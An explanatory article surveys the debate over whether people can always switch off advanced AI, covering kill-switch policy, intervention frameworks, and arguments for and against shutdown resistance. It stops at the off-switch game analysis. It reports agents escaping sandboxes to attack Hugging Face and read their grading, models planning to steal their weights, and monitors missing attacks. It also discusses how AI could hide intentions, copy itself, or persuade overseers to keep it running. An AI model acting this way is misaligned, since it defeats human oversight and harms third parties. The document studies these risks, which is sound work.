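# Will people always be able to switch off advanced AI?

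## What it means to keep an off-switch for AI

Whether people will always be able to switch off advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is disputed in AI safety and public policy. Some argue that people can always stop the machines because they build them, pay for them and supply their electricity. Others argue that sufficiently capable systems will find ways to prevent their own shutdown. A third view is that people may come to depend on AI too much to stop it, or may choose to hand over control. Still others hold that nobody can justifiably be certain about any of these claims.

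The question became a prominent political issue in September 2026. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall) recounts that, within about a week, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned over the risk to humanity's survival, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and its co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. President Donald Trump was unworried, saying that people would "always have something to stop them", according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites polling in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity,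 and half wanted a pause in development.

In policy writing, a kill switch is a mechanism prepared in advance for emergency shutdown. "Off-switch" is a broader term for any means by which people can stop an AI system, or replace it with another, and keep it off for as long as they want. A kill switch is one kind of off-switch. A court order or a customer's decision to change supplier can also be one, provided that the old system stays off.

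### Where a model runs

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by adjusting them repeatedly during training, which takes enormous amounts of computing power for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run a copy (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computing power than training, so an outsider who could never have built a model may still be able to run one.

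Most people use AI without ever handling the model's weights. A phone sends a request to a data centre, where chips run the model and send back an answer, so switching off the phone leaves the model running. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, starts from this point. The developer has a good deal of control because the weights stay on servers that it owns or rents. With an open-weight model, however, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

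An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, often using other software. Typically, an ordinary program passes the task to a model, carries out the commands the model returns, reports back the results and repeats. The agent usually also needs passwords or permissions for whatever it works on. An operator can therefore stop an agent by cutting off its access to the model, halting the program or revoking the permissions, and the model may continue to serve other users.

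### Four things one might want to stop

The smallest target for an off-switch is one running agent. Whoever deployed it can stop it by cutting off its computing power, as the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026). Axios describes a commercial tool for this from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

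A developer can stop a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic clearly showed in June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, Rozenshtein reports.

Stopping every copy of a model is a different job. Withdrawing a service does nothing about copies that someone has downloaded or stolen, or that an agent has placed on other machines. Papernot's example is an AI-driven computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine: defenders would have to interrupt all the copies at once, device by device. With open-weight models the spread is part of the design, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the resulting risks as irreversible once the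 weights are out. (How far the physical obstacles really protect a scattered model is a separate matter, which depends on hardware.)

At its broadest, an off-switch would cover all advanced AI. Thierry Poibeau, of the French research centre CNRS, told RTL Today's readers that no single person controls AI as a whole. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, nonetheless wants governments to build such a switch. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) uses the term for humanity's ability to monitor and restrict AI development. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian members of parliament that having an off-switch would mean having the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits if the political will appeared, not shutting down all AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting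 Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists many components, including thresholds of capability and computing power that trigger a response, criteria for which data centres need monitoring, and data-centre controls such as kill switches on chips.

Much of the public argument fails to distinguish between these targets. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Trump's remark was about stopping a robot one dislikes, while MIRI's proposal is about stopping an industry, so evidence that people can do the first does little to show whether they can do the second.

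### Four conditions for a usable switch

Whatever the target, a switch is usable only if four things hold together:

1. People notice the problem in time.
2. Someone has the technical means to stop the system.
3. Someone has the authority to use those means.
4. Those people are willing to bear the cost.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the ordinary argument for shutdown assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Those assumptions are reasonable for a model running on known machines with a tested shutdown procedure. They are less reasonable when the activity spans several organisations, or when other people and systems have already acted on what the AI produced.

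Authority is easy to overlook because in a factory the person next to the lever generally has it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop inference, end access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order these steps. Those provisions cover means and authority, but they cannot by themselves ensure that anyone notices a problem early or that a minister is willing to act on incomplete information.

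People's willingness to use an off-switch may be the hardest condition to secure in advance. Vermeer thinks "the incentives are just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because an owner who shuts down a system loses money and competitive position. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the costly case, people still have the means to regain control, and whether they have a working off-switch depends on how much they are willing to lose.

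For this reason, losing the off-switch is a broader idea than loss of control, the usual term for human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A perfectly obedient system that no government dares to stop would not fit that definition, though its off-switch would be of little use. The views in the following sections disagree about which of the four conditions will fail, if any, and each view is tested against all four.

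### Levels, owners and actions

The most practical account of the technical means of switching off AI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) sets out a scheme with three parts. An intervention level is a place in the chain of technology where someone can interrupt an AI system, from the hardware and buildings up to the software and networks through which the system acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have technical control over the switch. Each level also offers several intervention actions, some narrowly targeted and others broad.

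An off-switch can be as narrow as a network-level block on a single IP address (the numerical label of one internet connection) or as broad as an infrastructure-level action that disconnects an entire data centre. Blocking an address may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model, but it would be nearly useless against an agent that had escaped its test environment without its developer's knowledge. CSET expects that stopping such an agent would take a combination of broader switches and more coordination, and would do correspondingly more damage to bystanders.

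The switch may belong to someone other than the AI's developer. A company that rents out servers could cut off a model it did not build, and it might be the only party able to do so quickly. Whoever orders a shutdown therefore has to establish where the incident originates, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who owns the relevant switch, and how to verify that the shutdown worked. Someone who can operate a switch may also lack the authority to use it, as when an engineer has access to the breakers but no right to throw them.

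### Replacement

Stopping an AI system and replacing it are separate abilities. A hospital that can disconnect its AI within a minute will hesitate to do so if it has nobody left who can do the work. Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch because cutting it would also halt the legitimate work that runs on the same machines. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, writes that customers need a plan for the day someone else shuts down a service they rely on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that a shutdown plan must identify which functions have to continue by independent means.

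The available replacements depend on what is switched off. If it is one company's model, a competitor's may be able to take over the same day. Switching off all advanced AI would leave the work to people and older software, which could do it only if the people still had the skills and the software still ran. Easy switching between suppliers is therefore weak evidence that a society could do without AI altogether.

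### What makes anything hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI risk, whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. Sourbut answered with a list of six properties that make any system hard to unplug.

Two of these properties, rapidity and imperceptibility, prevent people from meeting the first condition, noticing in time. A rapid threat is like a flash flood, which arrives before anyone can act, even if they have the equipment to divert it. An imperceptible threat is like a coup by trusted officers, whose plans go unnoticed even though everyone knows they have power.

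Three more properties work mainly against the technical means. Robustness is the absence of a single point of failure, as in an ant colony, which survives the loss of any given worker. Defence is the ability to retaliate against an attack or deter one, as armies can. Expansionism means replication and growth, which make an invasive weed hard to clear. Sourbut singles it out because growth tends to bring the other properties.

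The last property, dependence, affects whether people are willing to switch an AI off. A large bank can be too big to fail because its collapse would ruin others, who will resist any attempt to close it. Dependence also affects authority, because it raises the question of who "we" are when we propose to unplug an AI.

None of these properties requires a wish to survive. Weeds and floods have no plans, and engineers build robustness into ordinary software because customers want services that keep running when a machine fails. An AI system could become hard to stop through commercial design alone, even if it would not resist being switched off. Sourbut adds that a system need not have all six properties to be hard to stop, since enough of any one may be sufficient.

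### What "always" adds

Trump said "always", which is a far stronger claim than "today" or "usually". Anyone can check a claim about today by stopping an existing system. "Usually" allows exceptions, as long as someone can repair the failures afterwards. "Always" covers every future year, including years when AI systems are much more capable than present ones, and every society, including those at war and those whose rulers like their AI as it is. One lasting failure would refute the claim, and even a small yearly chance of such a failure adds up over a long period.

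The size of the failure also matters. An agent evading its operators for a weekend would do little to refute the claim that people will always be able to switch off advanced AI, but a large country permanently losing the ability to stop the AI on its territory would refute it for that country, even if its neighbours can still stop theirs. Someone can therefore doubt "always" just because they think a lasting failure could happen somewhere, some day, without expecting a machine takeover or even thinking that losing the switch is likely. Predicting that people are bound to lose the switch is about as ambitious as predicting that they will always have it, since it rules out every future in which they keep it.

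## The case that people will always be able to switch AI off

The popular form of this view is President Trump's remark that people will "always" have something to stop the machines. In the version Axios printed, he went on, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Researchers who share his confidence rarely put it that way, and they give different reasons, any of which could be wrong without undermining the others. Some point out that AI runs on hardware that people own. Others argue that a machine has no instinct to survive unless someone gives it one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect societies to hand over power slowly and under many safeguards. A further argument is that people would have many chances to intervene before any disaster.

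### Buildings, chips and power lines

An AI model can only act while chips are running it. Those chips need constant electricity, and people own the buildings that house them and control the power supply. However clever a system becomes, people can stop it by cutting the power, without having to outwit it. Data centres also depend on people for repairs and would eventually break down without them, whereas people managed without data centres until recently.

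Michael Vermeer judges a local cutoff to be "probably technically trivial". Vermeer told Hall that cutting the servers' power or network connection could have been enough in the incidents seen so far. Existing cybersecurity and cryptographic tools can also isolate a system without cutting its power, and chip makers could design chips that stop working unless they receive a signal. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said in remarks carried by RTL Today that emergency shutdown is "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other machines and software.

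Vermeer, the expert whose words best support the popular version, does not hold it himself and attaches similar limits. He doubts that anyone could shut AI down worldwide or that owners would want to use a switch, and he points out that defenders have to know where the system is running. For the worst cases, he has explored AI agents that would hunt down and disrupt a rogue system, which would have little point if pulling a cable always worked.

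The physical argument shows that people have the technical means to stop AI on known machines, but it assumes that somebody has noticed the problem and doesn't explain why an owner would accept the loss. A company has the authority to switch off its own servers whenever it likes. However, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut an escaped system's electricity fast enough, given the legal uncertainties, the difficulty of locating the system and the backup power on site.

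### Machines without an instinct to survive

An advanced AI system would be easier to switch off if it did not resist. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs the company AMI Labs, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker both argue that it need not. In their view, intelligence is the ability to work out how to reach a goal, and it does not determine which goal to pursue. Animals fear death, and many compete for rank, because ancestors without those drives left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such ancestry, and the engineers who choose their goals need not include survival or dominance. A system could therefore be far more intelligent than any person and still be indifferent to being switched off.

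Pinker wrote in 2019 that one can always imagine a computer that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof", and his advice for dealing with it was "don't build one". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage.

Events in the summer of 2026 challenged this argument. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. But LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain the agents) that were "leaky and horribly designed", and laboratories that do not understand cybersecurity. He called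 the incidents "totally preventable". At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, he added that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

LeCun's reading fits the design argument, since agents searching for a grading scheme show no sign of wanting to survive or to rule. But it also exposes a gap in that argument. If the agents were obedient, their obedience did not keep them from attacking another company's systems when an attack served the task. An order to stop could get in the way of a task just as a sandbox does. Swoboda and colleagues argue that staying in operation is useful for almost any objective, because a system that no longer exists cannot achieve its objectives. On that account, a machine could resist shutdown without a survival instinct, and the disagreement is about whether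 engineers can reliably build systems that pursue a task hard and still stop when told to.

Pinker has also kept to his position, though in September he accepted that the dangers of AI are real, while suggesting that "doomerism" may be counterproductive (Pinker, 2026, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*). In November he distinguished AI safety from AI doom (Pinker, 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Four days later he appeared on a podcast where, according to the programme notes, the topics still included whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*). The blogger Scott Alexander was not persuaded by Pinker's letter and called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable" (Alexander, 2026, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*).

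If LeCun and Pinker are right about motives, people would find it easier to notice trouble, because a system with nothing to protect has no reason to hide, and the system would not resist being switched off. Whether people would have the authority and the willingness to switch it off would be as uncertain as before. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, also rejects the idea that AI's greatest risk is a will of its own, but he told RTL Today's readers that growing dependence on AI is the more concrete danger. Even if nobody needs to build a machine with a will of its own, somebody might. Pinker's advice works for as long as everyone able to build such a machine follows it, so for it to work always, every developer in every country would have to follow it from now on.

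### Slow adoption and many kinds of control

The most developed version of the optimistic view does not depend on what AI systems want. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) regard AI as a tool of the same broad kind as electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they argue that a system has only as much power, meaning the ability to change its environment, as people and organisations give it, so the place to intervene is between capability and power.

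Organisations have been slow to give AI control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products, which takes decades because people have to rearrange their work. Electric power barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

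Slow adoption means people give an AI system more power in small steps, as it proves reliable, and can switch it off at an early step with little disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run something important.

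They also think that public debate recognises too few kinds of control. In their view, having a person approve every action works poorly, because the person starts approving everything without checking or the firm loses to a less careful rival. The opposite extreme is relying on the AI's own good behaviour. The options in between include audits before release, live monitoring, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible and install circuit breakers, which halt a process automatically when it crosses a set limit. Regulators did this for share trading after the "flash crash" of 2010. A circuit breaker is especially useful as an off-switch because people decide in advance what they are willing to lose, so nobody has to find the nerve to act during a crisis.

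Narayanan and Kapoor expect that badly controlled AI will be too unreliable to make business sense. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had the most cautious reputation, came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, puts the case more bluntly, telling those who want to slow AI down that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, concede that the market did not make social media safe, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act.

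This argument bears on all four conditions for a usable switch. Monitoring helps people notice problems, access limits and circuit breakers give them the means to stop a system, licensing gives regulators the authority to do so, and gradual adoption limits what people would lose by stopping. The incidents of 2026 showed that parts of the argument were too optimistic. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to risks that arise while a developer is building and testing a model. The last admission matters most here, because slow adoption gives no protection against a system that causes harm before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's agents were undergoing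 an evaluation, and no hospital or bank had adopted them.

Kapoor and Narayanan still blame the problem mainly on neglected controls. They write that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that extra money would do more good in control than in alignment (giving AI systems the right aims). But they no longer expect control to largely take care of itself. They call for research into controlling more capable agents, for usable tools, and for changes inside companies so that staff adopt those tools. If this happens, they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace.

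Early results from the companies are mixed. According to Axios, OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, and that its responders must now pause a suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule makes stopping the default, which helps with the willingness to stop an AI as well as with noticing a problem. Anthropic's monitoring did less well in a test described in a report on its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitors missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

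Narayanan and Kapoor narrow their argument further by leaving out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry might favour fast adoption. They also describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but on what comes after it they say only "We do not know." Their argument covers the coming decades and doesn't address whether people will be able to switch AI off after that.

### Checkpoints before disaster

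Suppose that someone does build a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly everything, and that its goals conflict with human interests. Even then, some argue, it could not do its worst until people had let a series of opportunities pass. Swoboda and colleagues, a group made up mostly of philosophers, collected versions of this argument from the popular press and restated them as premises and a conclusion. In their reconstruction, people meet at least five checkpoints:

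1. They decide whether to build a superintelligence at all.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They decide whether to create a fully automated economy.
4. They decide whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can shut it down if it begins to pose a threat.

Each checkpoint offers an opportunity to intervene, so, the argument concludes, people are able to prevent the disaster.

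In an article, Blake Richards and others extend the physical argument from electricity to the whole economy. They argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy, make its chips and build its data centres. It would presumably want to preserve them, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. Only full automation would end that dependence, and the world would pass many milestones before reaching it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested a last check in 2016. When asked about AI causing human extinction, he asked whether people would not notice and then go about "turning these computers off". By 2023 Schmidt was himself warning of existential risk from AI, though chiefly from malicious use.

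Checkpoints are appealing because people need to succeed at only one. If they had an even chance of missing each of five checkpoints, and the chances were independent, they would miss all five about 3 per cent of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a race between companies or countries could lead people to build the system, automate the economy around it and refuse to turn it off. If a single cause like this decided the outcome at every checkpoint, having five would be hardly safer than having one.

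Swoboda and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that later checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into systems it had been refused access to and copy itself before any shutdown. This follows almost directly from their definition of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Readers who agree with them have reason to trust the later checkpoints, but those who expect AI to surpass people at planning and persuasion have to rely almost entirely on the decision whether to build such a system.

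That decision requires people to recognise a dangerous system before it exists and to agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Developers struggle to predict a new model's abilities, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Since then, Hall reports, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have quickly backed Dario Amodei's call for slower progress, but endorsing a slowdown is much easier than giving up a profitable model.

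The summer's incidents give some support to the idea that warnings will come early. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the public learned of the rogue agents while they were still far from causing serious harm, that the agents were bad at covering their tracks, and that the public reaction was fierce. This is evidence that people can notice in time, but it is biased, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in it. The checkpoint argument supports the claim that people will have the technical means to stop AI, most convincingly at the early stages. It shows that people will have opportunities to do so, but not who may take them or whether anyone will want to.

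### How sure the holders are

LeCun comes closest to claiming certainty. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superpowered system cannot suddenly appear and dominate people. This reason is too weak to support such a strong conclusion. Gradual progress makes a sudden takeover less likely, but people can also gradually lose the ability to switch a system off as more work comes to depend on it.

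Others make weaker claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say they cannot be certain and are describing what they see as the median outcome, which leaves much room for worse ones. Jerry Kaplan, an AI industry veteran, rejects the predictions of doom but still sees real risks elsewhere, according to the summary of an interview by Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in a podcast, reported by InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026), that nobody can control AI perfectly because its outputs are partly random. He compared AI to aircraft, which nobody controls perfectly either, since the wind moves them about. Early aircraft crashed and killed people, and engineers used the experience to make flying much safer. Ng grants that AI failures have already done harm, and expects developers to keep adding capability carefully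 while they improve control. On this view, a complete loss of control is not inevitable. This claim is far more modest than Trump's and much easier to defend.

Ng's comparison with aviation also applies only to AI failures that people can survive and reverse. Engineers could learn from a crash because it destroyed one aircraft and left everyone else free to ground the rest and change the design. Swoboda and colleagues warn that if superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

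## The case that advanced AI will prevent its own shutdown

People who expect advanced AI to prevent its own shutdown think that having a task to finish is enough reason for a machine to resist. They can still agree with LeCun and Pinker that a machine need not have an instinct to survive. If the argument about tasks is right, people could lose the technical means to stop an AI system even while they own the hardware it runs on.

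### From Turing to the coffee machine

The idea of controlling a thinking machine by cutting its power is almost as old as the computer. In his BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) imagined machines more intelligent than people. He thought that even if people kept them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans would feel greatly humbled as a species. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote this passage in *The Off-Switch Game* and examine how hard turning off the power would be, which the passage leaves open.

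The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These drives might make a system hard to switch off. For example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play once it is switched off, so it would give a very low score to any action that lets this happen. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) added that the robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources.

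*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an essay on Omohundro's website, applies the argument to roboticists' answer to nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" If a robot whose only goal is chess predicts that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist becomes a useful step, because the goal includes no penalty for murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained the logic to friends, though "very smart people" still argued vociferously against it.

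The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent could have almost any desire, including a desire to do nothing but make paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival, resources and the preservation of their present goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Bostrom as writing that even agents with no intrinsic concern for their survival would often care about it as a means to something else.

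Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling its off-switch becomes a step in completing the task. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes a passage in which Russell says the same holds for curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi, and "more or less *any* definite objective".

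### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument needs more premises than the coffee machine suggests:

1. An advanced AI system pursues a goal, in the sense that it behaves roughly as something would that was trying to achieve that goal as fully as possible.
2. The system will achieve its goal less fully, or less surely, if people switch it off.
3. It is capable enough to work this out and to find ways of preventing a shutdown.
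4. At least one of those ways costs less, by the measure of its goal, than the shutdown would.
5. Nothing in its goal gives it a stronger reason to let people stop it.
6. Therefore it will try to prevent its shutdown.
7. It is better at preventing a shutdown than people are at carrying one out.
8. Therefore it will succeed.

No step in the argument requires the machine to be conscious or to dislike anyone. But the first premise is open to dispute because it describes an idealised agent. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) grants this premise for the sake of argument but notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to that agent's decision rule.

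Researchers have proved versions of the claim that having a goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions (rules for scoring outcomes) make it optimal to keep a range of options open. As Clark recounts, many environments where someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries. The reasoning is similar to counting. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, that staying on leaves nine others within reach, and that an agent's goal ranks all ten at random. Nine times out of ten, the agent will need to stay on to reach its favourite outcome. But this result is about most possible goals, and developers do not choose a system's goals at random.

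### Useful is not the same as worth fighting for

Some philosophers doubt that most goals would give a machine reason to pursue survival, even if those goals were chosen at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that survival would be useful to a machine from the claim that it would be rational for the machine to pursue survival. People making the argument tend to conflate the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would just delay the delivery by hoarding resources or making itself more intelligent.

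Gallow then tests the convergence thesis with decision theory, assuming that a superintelligence's desires are chosen at random from all possible desires and working out which choices it would make more often than chance. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve present desires, and allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival. Gallow would not give better than even odds that such a machine makes the choices that promote its own survival, and concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

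Clark replies that the argument does not depend on goals being drawn at random. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the machine early makes success less likely, whatever other goals the machine might have had. This is correct, and it covers most tasks people would give an agent. But it shows only that the machine has some reason to avoid shutdown, and Clark accepts that one cannot predict what the machine will do without knowing how strong that reason is. Developers train agents on long tasks, which makes staying switched on more useful than it would be for a random goal, but they also train the same agents to follow instructions, including instructions to stop.

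Neth refers readers to a discussion by David Thorstad, another philosopher, who criticises the wider claim that AI threatens humanity's existence. Someone who shares that scepticism can still care about the off-switch, as Neth does, because a machine that people cannot stop could do great harm without wiping out humanity.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on waiting and warning signs

The argument that a machine would succeed in preventing its shutdown, rather than only try, needs a claim about how its abilities compare with people's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, make such a claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's companion website, a system smarter than people would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until nobody could respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, it could already have code running elsewhere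 on the internet. It might be running in a rogue state's data centre, or have worked out how to run smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers.

Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, this system never resists being unplugged, because it cooperates for as long as someone could still unplug it. It might not even need to escape. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, considers it disturbingly plausible that AI systems will persuade their overseers to leave them running.

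Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to ignore the warnings they do get. They report that developers have observed models planning to steal their own weights "with some regularity" and have dismissed each incident by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to count. No company responded by taking its models offline, which would have cost it revenue. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as long as this continues, an escape requires only an increase in capability that the companies are unprepared for.

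The companies' explanations may well have been correct each time, since a model too incompetent to escape poses little danger of escaping. But that explanation applies only to the current model, and the company's next model will be more competent. If developers dismiss every attempt until one works, no warning will make them stop before then. Companies do not dismiss every incident, though. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

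A harder problem for Yudkowsky and Soares is that a safe system would look the same from outside as one that hid its intentions until it could act on them. If capable systems hide their intentions well, good behaviour is only weak evidence that they are safe, but it isn't evidence of deception either. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about the most capable systems therefore depends largely on their theoretical argument, which includes the premise that nothing in the machine's goal makes it willing to stop. Most technical work on the off-switch has tried to design goals that would make a machine willing to stop.

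### Why a kind goal may not be enough

Clark argues that giving the machine a benevolent goal would protect people's lives but not their control over it. A machine whose goal is human welfare cannot achieve it by wiping out humanity, but it may still expect to do more good if nobody ever switches it off. It could prevent shutdown gently, by making itself indispensable or by influencing the few people with the authority to stop it.

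Clark's calculation depends on how few people could order a shutdown. Suppose that a thousand people could do so on behalf of eight billion, and that the machine's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, with equal weight for each person. Even ruining the lives of the thousand would then reduce the total by only about one part in eight million. A machine could accept that small loss in order never to be interrupted. The calculation assumes that the harm stays with those thousand people, and that the machine sees no value in anyone being able to correct it. A machine that expected people to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep the switch working, and that reason would not weaken as the population grew.

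### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell, turned this last possibility into a mathematical model. A robot is considering an action but does not know how much the action is worth to a particular human, whose interests it exists to serve. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off-switch. The human then gets whatever the action is worth, good or bad.
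- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose first that the human always judges correctly. If the robot defers, the human lets good actions go ahead and switches the robot off before bad ones, for a payoff of zero. Deferring is then never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is highly confident. The robot defers because the human's choice is information about what the human wants, not because it has an instinct to obey. It can use that information only if the switch works.

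To see how much human error matters, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *q* and −10 otherwise, and the human decides wrongly with probability *e*.

Acting at once is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. If the robot defers, it gains 10 when the action is good and the human rightly allows it, which has probability *q*(1 − *e*). It loses 10 when the action is bad and the human wrongly allows it, which has probability (1 − *q*)*e*. Otherwise, the human switches it off and the result is zero. Deferring is therefore worth 10*q*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *q*)*e*, which simplifies to 10*q* − 10*e*.

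| Robot's confidence that the action is good (*q*) | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |
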